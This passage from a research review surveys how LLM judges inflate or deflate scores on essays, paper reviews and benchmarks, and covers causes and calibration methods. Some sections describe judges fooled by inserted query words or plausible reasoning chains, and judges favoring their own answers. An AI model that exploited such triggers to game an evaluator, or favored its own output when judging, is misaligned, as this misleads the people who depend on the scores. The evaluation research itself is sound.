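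Changing the structure of the rubric had larger effects. When the judges gave 125 of the Portuguese essays a single score from 0 to 1,000 instead of five separate scores, severity shifted by up to 0.79 standard deviations for some judges and by up to 0.41 in the opposite direction for others. If the unit is the standard deviation of the human scores, which is about 180 points on this exam, the largest shift is about 140 points. That is as large as the change between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, even though the essays, language and models stayed the same.

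### Reviews of research papers

LLM judges' severity may be specific to essays, and the results differ for conference papers. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review 898 papers submitted to the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Each model listed strengths and weaknesses and gave an overall rating of up to 10. They ran the models at temperature 0 and compared each rating with the average rating from the paper's official reviewers.

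Most of the models were too lenient. Llama 3.3 70B was the most lenient, rating papers too high by 1.50 points on ICLR 2023, 1.81 on ICLR 2025 and 2.43 on NeurIPS 2022. It gave 97% of the ICLR 2025 papers at least an 8. GPT-5.4 was too severe by 0.45 points on ICLR 2023 and 0.54 on ICLR 2025. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini was too severe at all three conferences and gave none of the ICLR 2025 papers an 8.

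Li and colleagues also broke the ratings down by research area. On the ICLR 2023 papers, three Google Gemini models, two Qwen models and Llama 3.3 rated every area too high. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini rated most areas too low. The other four models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three older and smaller GPT models, rated some areas too high and others too low. Models from the same company can therefore err in different directions, as OpenAI's did here.

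Errors also varied by area within each group. The six lenient models rated papers 1.2 to 1.75 points too high in areas such as deep learning and self-supervised learning, but only 0.3 to 0.8 points too high in infrastructure and theory. The four mixed models rated infrastructure papers 0.2 to 0.7 points too low. These figures are averages, and in some areas where a model's average was nearly right, its ratings of individual papers ranged from about 2 points too low to 4 points too high.

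The size of these offsets depends partly on how the researchers chose the papers. They took roughly equal numbers from each decision level, so about three-quarters of the ICLR 2025 sample are accepted papers. They found that models overrate weak papers in particular, so a sample with the usual mix of submissions would probably show more leniency.

Llama 3.3 scored the Portuguese essays too high by 3% of the range and the research papers too high by 17% to 27%. It scored the English essays too low by 19%, which nobody could have predicted from the other two results.

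### How much depends on the choice of judge

Differences between judges could still be unimportant if other things affected scores more. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) measured this on two benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing models. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, with answers scored from 1 to 10. MindEval has 50 simulated conversations about mental health, scored from 1 to 5. Five models did each task several times, and the same five judged all the results, including their own.

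The researchers treated each score as a sum of five parts: the average for the model under test, an effect of the question, an effect of the particular answer, the judge's offset and a remainder. Their offsets are relative to the average of the five judges, as there were no human scores. Suppose that a benchmark has *n* questions, the model answers each one *m* times, and *K* judges from a panel of *P* score every answer. The variance of the model's average score is then

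σ²(question)/*n* + σ²(answer)/*nm* + σ²(remainder)/*nmK* + [σ²(judge)/*K*] × (*P* − *K*)/(*P* − 1)

Adding questions shrinks the first three terms but does not change the last. With a single judge, the last term is σ²(judge), and it reaches zero only when the whole panel scores everything.

For Qwen 2.5 7B's answers on MT-Bench, the variance was 1.53 for questions, 0.27 for answers, 0.95 for judges and 1.49 for the remainder, so judges account for less than a quarter of the variance in a single score. But results are reported as averages. Averaging over 80 questions cuts the other three terms to 0.04 in total and leaves the judge term at 0.95, which is then 96% of the variance. In standard deviations, the choice of judge moves Qwen's average by about 1 point on the ten-point scale, and everything else together moves it by 0.2. The judge's share of the variance in the average was above 94%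 for all five models on MT-Bench.

The same reasoning applies to Sunkavalli's essays, where the judge's general severity made up only 16.7% of the variance in single scores. Averaging over a large group of students cancels most of the other variation but leaves the judge's severity.

The five judges also disagreed about which model was best on MT-Bench, and three different models came first depending on the judge. Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges across questions so that each grades an equal share. This takes no more calls than using one judge throughout. In simulations with five calls per question, the winner differed from the full panel's choice 20% of the time with rotation and 51% with a single judge.

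Rotation removes only the differences between judges, so any error they share remains. All eleven judges were too severe on the English essays, and their average would still have been below the trained raters' scores by 19% of the score range.

Gemini 3 Flash's offset also changed direction between the two benchmarks. The published averages imply that it scored 0.77 points above the panel on MT-Bench, making it the most lenient of the five judges, but 0.16 points below the panel on MindEval. Of the other judges with large offsets, Llama 3.3 scored above the panel on both benchmarks, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored below it on both. On MindEval, Sonnet 4.6 scored the other four models below the panel's average but its own answers 0.41 points above it.

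### Judges released in the second half of 2026

Newer judges also err in both directions. Rao and Callison-Burch's main comparison used three LLM judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released on July 9, 2026; Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google made generally available on September 2; and V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek released on September 10. All three scored the learner essays too low, by 14% to 26% of the range, measured against the raters' unrounded average. The older judges were similarly severe on the ASAP essays. But Luna and DeepSeek scored slightly too high on chatbot replies that had to use a given fact.

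Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found much smaller offsets. They had ten models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash, rate more than 500 sentences for sentiment and more than 500 for toxicity. Ten people had rated each sentence in the sentiment set, and fifteen had rated each one in the toxicity set. They tested every combination of the ten models, four number scales and three prompt lengths, then converted all the scores to a 1-to-7 scale. The offset, ignoring its sign, averaged 0.11 points, which is just under 2% of the range and close to the gap between trained essay raters.

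The task probably explains more of this than the models' age does, since judges released in the same months were far too severe on essays. A single sentence gives a judge little to weigh, and people largely agree about its sentiment. They agreed less about toxicity, where the average offset was about twice as large (0.16 points, compared with 0.07 for sentiment).

Vaugrante and Hagendorff give the best evidence that a judge can have a stable tendency of its own. The choice of model determined the direction of the error more than the scale or the prompt did, and each model tended to err in the same direction on both tasks, sentiment and toxicity. A high number is favorable for sentiment but unfavorable for toxicity, so each model's bias seems to be toward higher or lower numbers rather than toward favorable or unfavorable verdicts.

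The scale still mattered for toxicity, where changing only the scale moved the offset by as much as 0.93 points. Most of this came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which the judges scored toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. The researchers suspect that the models treated 0 as "neutral" when it was only the middle of the scale.

In a second experiment, the same ten models decided whether 600 answers to very hard exam questions were correct, with the right answer in front of them. They were 96.5% accurate on average, but their mistakes differed in kind. When Gemini 3.7 Flash made a mistake, it had accepted a wrong answer 97% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Terra the figure was 41%. From the published error counts, one can work out that Gemini accepted 5.6 percentage points too many answers and Terra 0.8 points too few. (Another Gemini model had written the answers, which may have made Gemini 3.7 Flash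 more lenient. The researchers also settled most of the "true" labels by the judges' own near-unanimous vote, so an error that almost all the judges shared would not show up.)

Changing only the prompt turned Terra from too lenient to too strict. Its acceptance rate was about 1.1 percentage points too high with a short prompt and about 2.8 points too low with a long one. Under the long prompt, judges had to check the reasoning as well as the result, and reject an answer for one critical error even if the final result looked plausible. Nine of the ten models were stricter with the long prompt than with the short one.

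### No direction common to all judges

The next table lists offsets from several studies. It gives the date of each study because a hosted model may change later. For yes-or-no verdicts, the offset is the excess share of answers that the judge accepted.

| Judge | Task | Scale | Offset | % of range | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Portuguese essays | 0–1,000 | +30 | +3 | Sunkavalli, August 2026 |
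| Llama 3.3 70B | English essays | four scales | | −19 | Sunkavalli, August 2026 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Research papers | 1–10 | +1.50 to +2.43 | +17 to +27 | Li and colleagues, May 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Portuguese essays | 0–1,000 | −56 | −6 | Sunkavalli, August 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Portuguese essays | 0–1,000 | −189 | −19 | Sunkavalli, August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Answers about Arabic culture | % of points | +6.1 | +6 | Abdoli and colleagues, 2026 |
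| GPT-5.4 | Answers about Arabic culture | % of points | −1.1 | −1 | Abdoli and colleagues, 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | Research papers (ICLR) | 1–10 | −0.45 and −0.54 | −5 and −6 | Li and colleagues, May 2026 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Replies to questions | 0–100 | +23.0 | +23 | Tiwari, September 2026 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Replies to questions | 0–100 | +9.5 | +10 | Tiwari, September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Learner essays | 1–5 | −1.04 | −26 | Rao and Callison-Burch, September 2026 |
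| GPT-5.6 Luna | Replies using a given fact | 3 levels | +0.12 | +6 | Rao and Callison-Burch, September 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Learner essays | 1–5 | −0.54 | −14 | Rao and Callison-Burch, September 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Learner essays | 1–5 | −0.93 | −23 | Rao and Callison-Burch, September 2026 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Correctness of exam answers | yes or no | +5.6 points | +6 | Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026 |
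| GPT-5.6 Terra | Correctness of exam answers | yes or no | −0.8 points | −1 | Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026 |

LLM judges are neither lenient nor severe in general, though people often call them lenient. Whether a score is too high or too low depends on the combination of judge, version, task and rubric. Changing any one of these can reverse the direction of the error or shift it by a tenth of the scale or more.

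Some patterns hold within a task. The eleven judges that graded the ASAP essays and the three LLM judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's main comparison all scored English essays too low, regardless of the judge's maker or age. Small open models tended to score too high in Tiwari's study and when Yu and colleagues had four of them rate search results. These patterns may help predict the direction of a judge's error before measuring it, but a guess carried over from another task can be badly wrong, as with Llama 3.3.

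The scoring dimension also matters, as it did on the learner essays. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded answers to 30 questions on several dimensions. On completeness, it disagreed with the majority of the human annotators seven times and gave the lower score every time. If both directions were equally likely, seven disagreements would all go the same way only 1 time in 64. Gemini may be harsher than this suggests, because the researchers settled ties between annotators by taking the lowest score.

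## Why judges inflate or deflate scores

The same judge can score one kind of text too high and another too low, so no single cause can explain every offset. Researchers have suggested about ten causes. Some would raise scores, some would lower them, and some, such as the wording of the prompt, could do either. Each can be tested by changing the suggested cause and checking whether scores move, but researchers have done this for only some of them.

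### Reluctance to reject

A judge that accepts nearly everything will be about right on good work and far too generous to bad work. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) calls this "agreeableness bias". In the study, 14 models wrote comments to help high-school students fix 366 faulty Python programs, and the same 14 models then judged each comment valid or invalid. Human experts labeled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid, for example because they suggested a wrong fix or referred to code that was not in the program.

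Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. With so few invalid comments, a judge can do this and still have high overall accuracy. If 92.5% of the comments are valid, a judge that accepts 96% of the valid ones and rejects 25% of the invalid ones accepts 94.4% overall, 1.9 percentage points too many. If half the comments are valid, the same judge accepts 85.5%, 35.5 points too many. The offset is nearly twenty times as large even though the judge behaves the same way in both cases.

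Gemini 2.5 Pro, the exception, rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, the most of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the fewest. At those rates, it would look harsh on good work, accepting 11.5 percentage points too few comments when 92.5% are valid, and lenient on mediocre work, accepting about 15 points too many when half are valid.

The judges may have missed the errors rather than been reluctant to reject the comments. All 14 accepted more than a quarter of the invalid comments, which suggests that some errors were hard to find. A judge that accepted only comments with subtle errors would not be reluctant, but Jain and colleagues did not sort the errors by difficulty. The prompt may also have contributed, because it contained a worked example with the verdict "valid". Repeating the test with an invalid comment as the example would show whether this mattered.

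Jain and colleagues also worked out a correction. Let *g* be the share of a model's comments that are valid, *a* the share of valid comments that a judge accepts, and *r* the share of invalid comments that it rejects. The share of all comments that the judge accepts is then

*p* = *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *r*)

and anyone who knows *a* and *r* can solve for *g*:

*g* = (*p* − 1 + *r*) / (*a* + *r* − 1)

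For the agreeable judge above, the denominator is only 0.96 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.21. An error of one percentage point in *p* becomes an error of almost five points in *g*, so correcting a single judge this way is risky. The researchers instead used 196 acceptance rates (14 judges for each of 14 models) to estimate 42 unknowns together: one value of *g* for each model and the two rates for each judge. A penalty kept the estimates close to the human labels where those were available.

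Without human labels, the largest error in *g* was 15.8 points, because a high acceptance rate can mean either good comments or a lenient judge. With labels for five models, it fell to 1.2 points. The best voting rule, which threw out a comment if at least four of the 14 judges rejected it, had a largest error of 2.8 points. However, the correction takes a lot of human work, because each model's output had roughly 870 to 1,230 comments to label. Each test covered only one labeled model, because the other five were used for fitting. The method also assumes that a judge's two rates are the same for every model, which would be false if one model's mistakes were harder to spot than another's.

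Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern on a graded scale. They had four small open models rate search results that human assessors had graded from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The table gives results for the 2019 collection first and the 2020 collection second.

| Judge | Rated too high (%) | Rated too low (%) | Mean signed error (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.8 / 66.5 | 8.4 / 5.4 | +0.74 / +0.90 |
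| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.7 / 51.1 | 12.2 / 8.0 | +0.56 / +0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.2 / 55.1 | 10.5 / 7.5 | +0.56 / +0.65 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 47.0 / 44.6 | 10.3 / 6.6 | +0.46 / +0.52 |

The judges usually called an irrelevant passage slightly or fairly relevant and rarely gave it the top grade. Yu and colleagues describe this as a systematic reluctance to use the lowest label. The scale itself may explain some of this, because a judge can't rate a passage too low if the assessors gave it a 0. Even random errors would therefore raise the average where many passages are irrelevant. Judges can err in either direction on passages that the assessors graded 1 or 2. If those errors were balanced, there would be little reason to infer reluctance.

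The researchers also had the judges pick the more relevant of two passages, once in each order. The judges changed their pick when the order changed on 24% to 45% of the pairs, but picked the less relevant passage both times on only 4% to 10%. They seem to fail to tell the passages apart more often than they consistently pick the less relevant one.

### Words and length that suggest quality

Yu and colleagues then looked for features that trigger a high grade. They took passages that both the assessors and the judge had called irrelevant and added one sentence to the start of each. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version answered the question without using its words, by stating that "orange cyprinids" get bigger throughout their lives. A second mentioned "goldfish" and "grow" only as an example of word grouping. The third was the query itself.

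Passages that repeated the query often received the top grade. Gemma gave it to most of them, while Mistral and Qwen did so less often. Listing the query's words also raised the grades, though Qwen still mostly gave 0. Yet the sentence that answered the question usually received only a 1 or a 2. If the judges were responding to meaning alone, that sentence should have received the highest grades, and repeating the query or listing its words should have had no effect.

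The effect of length is less clear. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote passages to be shorter, longer, or in the active or passive voice. Voice made no systematic difference. Shorter versions got lower grades from all four judges. Longer versions got higher grades when the original's grade was low, but sometimes got lower grades when it was high. The result for longer versions may be partly due to chance, because the researchers chose passages by the grade the judge first gave them, and an unusually low or high grade tends to move back toward the average when anything about the text changes. Gemini checked its own rewrites for changes in meaning, so it may have missed cases where a shorter version lost information that a searcher would want.

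### Reasoning that comes with the answer

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested how a judge grades an answer when it can also see the reasoning the answering model wrote first. The judge wrote no analysis of its own. In one test, Qwen3-32B answered 500 factual questions and got 35.6% of them right. Qwen3-8B, the judge, accepted 63.8% of the answers when it saw them alone and 93.6% when it also saw the reasoning.

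With a reasoning chain, Qwen3-8B accepted 91% of the wrong answers, up from 57% without one. If the chain had helped the judge tell which answers were sound, it should have accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones.

Stronger judges sometimes became stricter instead, but this depended on who wrote the reasoning. The table shows the percentage of answers that three judges accepted, first without the reasoning and then with it.

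| Answers by | Correct | Qwen3-8B as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.2 | 57.8 → 88.0 | 44.0 → 41.2 | 43.0 → 18.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6 | 63.8 → 93.6 | 51.8 → 56.8 | 11.8 → 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.4 | 46.6 → 94.2 | 52.8 → 91.6 | 48.8 → 69.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly 20 points too many of Qwen3-8B's answers when it didn't see the reasoning and 4 points too few when it did. But all the judges accepted more of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers when they saw its reasoning, and GPT-4o went from accepting 6 points too many to 45. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible even when it leads to a wrong answer. The exact rates also depend on the prompt, which told the judge to reply "certain" if it was sure that the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. If a judge found an answer likely but not certain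 to be correct, its reply would count as a rejection, which may be why Claude accepted so few of Qwen3-32B's answers.

To test what makes judges accept a chain, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of Qwen3-8B's chains, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. On this set of questions, the statements cut Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate from 91% to 61%, GPT-4o's from 49% to 18% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24% to 1%. They also made the chains longer, so length alone can't explain why judges accept a chain. A smooth, coherent argument seems to matter more. The same statements had less effect on Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o when placed at the end of the chain. Making all four opening statements false lowered acceptance further for some judges, but GPT-4o's acceptance rate was 23%, slightly higher than the 18% with true statements.

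### Self-preference

A judge may also favor its own text, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed to do in Zhu and colleagues' study. However, a model's own text may actually be better, and on open-ended tasks it is hard to tell whether it is.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided this problem by using mathematics, general-knowledge and programming questions with checkable answers. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven other models. In mathematics, when exactly one of the two answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, its own was right 97% of the time, so most of its self-preference was justified. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its own answer was seldom the wrong one. When their own answer was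 wrong and the other was right, stronger models generally preferred their own more often than weaker models did, though the trend was weak for programming. Reasoning before the verdict made this mistake less frequent.

A judge may favor its own wrong answer without preferring its own writing. If it got a problem wrong the first time, it may make the same mistake when checking answers, and will then approve any answer that agrees with it. One could test this by showing the judge another model's answer with the same mistake. If the judge chose that answer as often as its own, authorship would not be the cause.

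One result from Tu and colleagues supports the simpler explanation. Qwen3-8B accepted its own answers at almost the same rate whether or not they were presented as its own. It accepted 61.4% when asked to judge its answers immediately after writing them, and 61.7% when it graded its answers as an outside judge that could see the reasoning.

Chen and colleagues studied choices between two answers, so their results do not show how many points self-preference adds to a score. Self-preference also can't explain why judges inflate the grades of texts they had no part in writing, such as the original search passages.

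### Leniency like that of human managers

Managers who rate their staff on a five-point scale rarely use the bottom two grades. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) found that GPT-5-mini does much the same when rating the 2024 performance of S&P 500 chief executives, given only each person's name and company. In one version of the prompt, each grade stood for a fifth of the group, from 1 for the worst 20% to 5 for the best 20%. The average should therefore have been 3, so the offset can be calculated without human ratings. The model's average was 3.57. It gave only 0.2% of the executives a 1 and 3.4% a 2. Rating five people at a time raised the share of 1s to just 0.8% and also raised the average.

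GPT-5-mini was also lenient with job applications. It wrote them at five prescribed levels of quality, then rated them in separate calls. On an ordinary scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", it gave most of the worst applications a 2 or a 3. Some of those grades may have been fair, since a fluent model may not write a truly bad application even when told to. GPT-5-mini did much better when it rated five applications at once and each grade stood for a fifth of all the applications. It then used each grade about 20% of the time.

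In a third test, the model's grades on the scale of fifths were no longer too high when it had objective information. It rated data-entry workers by the number of images they had transcribed correctly on one page, and it was given the average and spread for all 780 workers. Human supervisors with the same information rated workers about 10 points higher out of 100 when the rating determined a bonus. The bonus did not change the model's ratings, so the model does not seem to inflate ratings out of kindness, as the supervisors did.

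Rilke and Sliwka suggest that models learn leniency from human-written training text, which tends to be positive about people's performance, but they did not test this. If models were just as lenient in fields where written assessments are usually harsh, that would count against their explanation.

Even if the explanation is right, it does not easily account for over-confident scores as measured here, because a judge that copied human leniency exactly would agree with lenient human raters and have an offset of zero. Copied leniency inflates scores only relative to an objective standard, like the fifths above, or to raters stricter than the people whose writing the model learned from.

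### Literal reading, small faults and top marks

Most of the evidence about severity comes from essay grading, and even there not every judge is severe. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models grade 1,000 essays by American students from 1 to 6. Twelve of the models scored below the human raters on average, and the models' average offsets from the human scores ranged from −0.49 to +0.28 points. The offsets of two DeepSeek-V4 versions differed by 0.32 points. Any cause of severity must therefore affect some models more than others, even within one family.

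One suggested cause of low scores is that judges read rubrics too literally. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study of learner essays, the top level of the grammar scale is labeled "native-like". Few learners of English write like native speakers, so a rater who knows this may give the top level to an essay that is very good for a learner, while a judge that takes the label literally will not. Consistent with this, Jev and GPT-5.6 Luna scored furthest below the raters on grammar. Jev's maker also warns that it may read negations and the scope of a statement too literally. But Rao and Callison-Burch told the LLM judges to pay attention to negations and scope, and the judges still scored the essays too low. If rewriting the scale to describe observable features left scores just as low, literal reading would be an unlikely cause.

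Judges may also deduct too much for small faults. Rao and Callison-Burch cite earlier work in which LLM essay graders penalized minor errors that people tend to overlook. But *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) describes an LLM-based scoring system whose scores hardly changed until more than 30% of the characters were wrong, whereas human raters in earlier research had scored texts with and without spelling mistakes very differently. The LLM system graded the content of answers, where spelling was supposed to be irrelevant, while an essay judge usually has to grade the language as well. A better test would be to correct only the minor errors in some essays and have both judges and people score both versions. If the judges' scores rose no more than the human ones, excessive penalties for minor errors could not explain the judges' severity.

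The human raters put 36.3% of the learner-essay scores at level 4 or 5, while Jev and the three LLM judges put at most 4.2% there. But any judge that scores everything too low will give few top marks, so these figures alone don't show that the judges avoid the top of the scale in particular. Rangel and Davalos's results suggest that judges avoid both ends, since 97% of their models' scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. A simple test would be to add a level above the current top one. A judge that merely avoids the end of the scale should then give the old top mark more often.

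### Conventions missing from the prompt

Human raters may follow conventions that aren't in the judge's rubric. For instance, they may have seen sample essays for each level or agreed on how many points to deduct for an unfinished argument. A judge that has only the rubric would have to guess these conventions.

Rao and Callison-Burch think such conventions may explain the low scores on six of their seven panels with graded levels. They inferred this from the judges' errors by working out which conventions would have led the raters to a different score, and they had no separate data to check the result.

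There is good evidence that the errors share a cause. On the errors about which Jev was most confident, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. If the judges had erred independently, the figure would have been about 50%, even allowing for how often each judge gives that answer anyway. But missing conventions are only one thing the judges have in common, and they may also have learned from similar training data.

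This account explains the results of Perplexity's Decider less easily. The Decider was given the same rubrics, and with one way of asking the question it matched the human label on 51.0% of the learner-essay scores, about as often as a human rater matched the other raters (51.4%). The missing conventions evidently did not hurt its performance on these essays. It may have learned similar conventions from its training data, which include human ratings of other texts, but Rao and Callison-Burch regard the result as unexplained.

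They also describe experiments that would test the idea:

- Give the judges sample essays for each level and a grammar scale without the "native-like" label. If the conventions are what is missing, scores should rise toward the raters' level.
- Replace the researchers' version of each rubric with the instructions that the raters actually followed. If the offsets stay the same, any missing convention must be one that the raters' written instructions leave out too.
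- Have untrained people score the texts with the judges' rubrics. If these people also score too low, the rubric is probably at fault. If they score like the trained raters, the cause is more likely to lie in the models.

Sample essays could also raise scores because a judge may shift its scores toward any score in the prompt. The test with untrained people avoids that problem.

Rangel and Davalos may have found one unstated convention, that raters reward length. The human scores correlated more strongly with essay length (a rank correlation of 0.73) than the typical model's scores did (0.42). The typical model scored the shortest fifth of the essays 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low. Models also agreed best with the raters on the essay topics where the human scores depended least on length. But long essays may also develop their arguments more fully, and the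 raters may have rewarded that instead of length. One could test this by padding essays with sentences that add nothing and asking trained raters to score both versions.

### Details of the scoring prompt

Some causes lie outside the model. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* changed parts of the scoring prompt but kept the texts the same. The usual prompt listed the score levels from 1 to 5. Other versions listed them from 5 to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. Others included a reference answer labeled with its score. The study tested five judges at temperature 0, so sampling should not explain the differences in scores.

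Changing the order and labels of the levels mostly affected how the judges ranked the texts. GPT-4o's correlations with the reference scores usually changed by 0.03 or less. Qwen3-8B was more sensitive, and on one benchmark a random order of levels cut its rank correlation from 0.66 to 0.51. The other judges gave each score about as often as before, so order and labels probably explain little of the offsets.

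The reference answer had a much larger effect. When it was marked with a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B tended to give scores close to that number. A reference answer with a low score could therefore make a lenient judge harsh. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of all answers a 5 under the usual prompt, but it was less generous when the reference answer was marked 5, perhaps because the reference showed how good an answer had to be to deserve that score.

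The experiment doesn't show whether the judges followed the reference answer's score or its quality. The researchers had models write a suitably weak answer for each low score, so score and quality always changed together. Attaching different scores to the same answer would separate the two effects.

The prompt can't fully explain why judges inflate or deflate scores. Sunkavalli's judges still differed widely under a reworded rubric, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff's models mostly kept erring in the same direction when the scale or prompt changed.

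### Which causes researchers have tested

In the table, "intervention" means that researchers changed the suspected cause itself and measured the effect on judges.

| Suggested cause | Effect on scores | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Query words in the text | Higher | Intervention |
| Length of the text | Mixed | Intervention for search results, correlation for essays |
| Reasoning shown with the answer | Usually higher for weak judges, mixed for strong ones | Intervention |
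| Reference answer with a score | Toward that score | Intervention, but quality and score changed together |
| Order and labels of the levels | Little change on average | Intervention |
| Reluctance to reject | Higher | Pattern of errors |
| Self-preference | Higher for the judge's own text | Comparison with checkable answers; authorship not isolated |
| Leniency learned from human text | Higher | Similarity to human ratings |
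| Literal reading of the rubric | Lower | Pattern of errors |
| Heavy penalties for small faults | Lower | Conflicting, and the one intervention concerned content scoring |
| Reluctance to give top marks | Lower | Pattern of errors |
| Conventions missing from the prompt | Mostly lower | Inferred from errors |

Most of the successful interventions explain why judges inflate scores. Researchers have studied deflation mainly by comparing judges' scores with human scores and looking for an explanation afterward, so it is still unclear why so many judges grade essays too harshly.

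An intervention also shows only that something can change scores, not how much of the offset in ordinary grading it causes. For example, putting the query at the start of a passage can completely fool a small judge, but few real search results begin that way. Measuring a cause's contribution would require removing it from ordinary grading and seeing how much of the offset goes away.

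## Errors that change along the scale, and how far calibration removes them

Subtracting a judge's offset corrects its scores only if the judge makes the same error on weak and strong texts. Many judges score weak texts too high and strong ones too low, so their scores bunch around the middle of the scale. Researchers call this scale compression or central tendency bias.

A judge's mean signed error can be near zero even when its errors change along the scale. Suppose a judge gives a 2 to every text that humans score 1, a 3 to every 3 and a 4 to every 5. Its errors are +1, 0 and −1, which average to zero if there are as many 1s as 5s. Its scores also correlate perfectly with the human scores. The same judge would look lenient on a set of mostly weak texts and harsh on a set of mostly strong ones.

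Rangel and Davalos tested 18 open-weight models on a six-point essay scale. On average, the models gave 2.15 to essays that human raters scored 1, and 4.00 to essays that the raters scored 6. Kimi-K2.6 also compressed scores in this way, although its offset was only −0.01 points.

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities on the usual 0–100 scale. The researchers used a fifth of the assignments to choose prompts and fit corrections, and measured errors on the rest.

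| Human mark | Average error of the models' marks |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above (a First) | −11.9 |

Each model's overall offset at each university was only −0.8 to −4.2 points. When human markers put two assignments 10 points apart, the models put them 2.5 to 3 points apart on average.

Compression toward the middle of the scale can be milder. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), a Gemma model sorted 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test into low, medium and high bands. It rated 42.3% of the low essays and 27.0% of the high ones as medium. These figures exaggerate the compression because errors at either end of a three-band scale can only go toward the middle. The model put 60.1% of all essays in the medium band, compared with 54.3% in the official scores.

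### Regression to the mean

In Sunkavalli's study of Portuguese essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth an average of 216 points below it. These gaps overstate how much the judges compress the scale, because the human scores used to sort the essays into fifths contain errors.

Some essays get very high human scores because they are very good, and others partly because a rater overrated them. If 70% of the variance in human scores reflects real differences in quality and 30% is rater error, essays scored 200 points above the mean are, on average, only 140 points above it in quality. A judge that measured quality perfectly would seem to score these essays 60 points too low, and essays scored 200 points below the mean 60 points too high. This effect, called regression to the mean, looks just like compression.

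One way to avoid the problem is to compare the spread of scores without grouping the texts. Removing rater error would multiply the standard deviation of human scores by the square root of their reliability. Rangel and Davalos cite an agreement of 0.745 between human raters on their essays, so a perfect judge's scores should have roughly 0.86 times the human spread. The typical model's scores had 0.62 times the human spread, which is narrower than rater error alone can explain.

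Sunkavalli used a more direct check on the English essays, which two trained raters had scored independently. This check grouped the essays by the first rater's scores and used the second rater's scores as the reference within each group. If the first rater overrated some essays by chance, the second rater had no reason to overrate the same ones, so the second rater's average for a group is a fair measure of its quality.

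The four essay sets gave three different answers:

- On the first and seventh sets, compression remained for all eleven judges. From the weakest essays to the strongest, the median judge's error moved downward by 0.72 points on a scale with a range of 5 and by 3.28 points on a scale with a range of 12.
- On the second set, there was no compression.
- On the eighth set, the long narratives, the pattern reversed. The median judge's error moved upward by 2.04 points on a scale with a range of 25, so judges were relatively harder on weak essays.

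Sunkavalli also put the first rater in the judge's place as a placebo test. On the two sets with compression, the first rater's errors moved upward, as expected from rater noise, so noise can't have produced the judges' downward trend. The Portuguese essays have only one human score each, so this check isn't possible for them, and the figures of +62 and −216 are upper limits.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) took a similar precaution with conference papers. It grouped papers by one randomly chosen human review and compared the remaining human reviews with reviews written entirely by LLMs. The LLM reviews gave higher scores in every group, and their scores for soundness, presentation and contribution hardly rose with the quality of the paper. Compression and leniency can thus occur together, so that the judge overrates even good papers, but less than bad ones.

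### Three ways to correct the scores

Sunkavalli compared three methods of calibration:

- A constant offset adds the same number of points to every score.
- A linear mapping replaces a judge's score *J* with *a* + *bJ*. The value of *b* stretches or shrinks the gaps between texts.
- Equipercentile mapping matches ranks. If a judge's score of 520 is higher than 80% of its scores, the mapping replaces it with the human score that is higher than 80% of the human scores.

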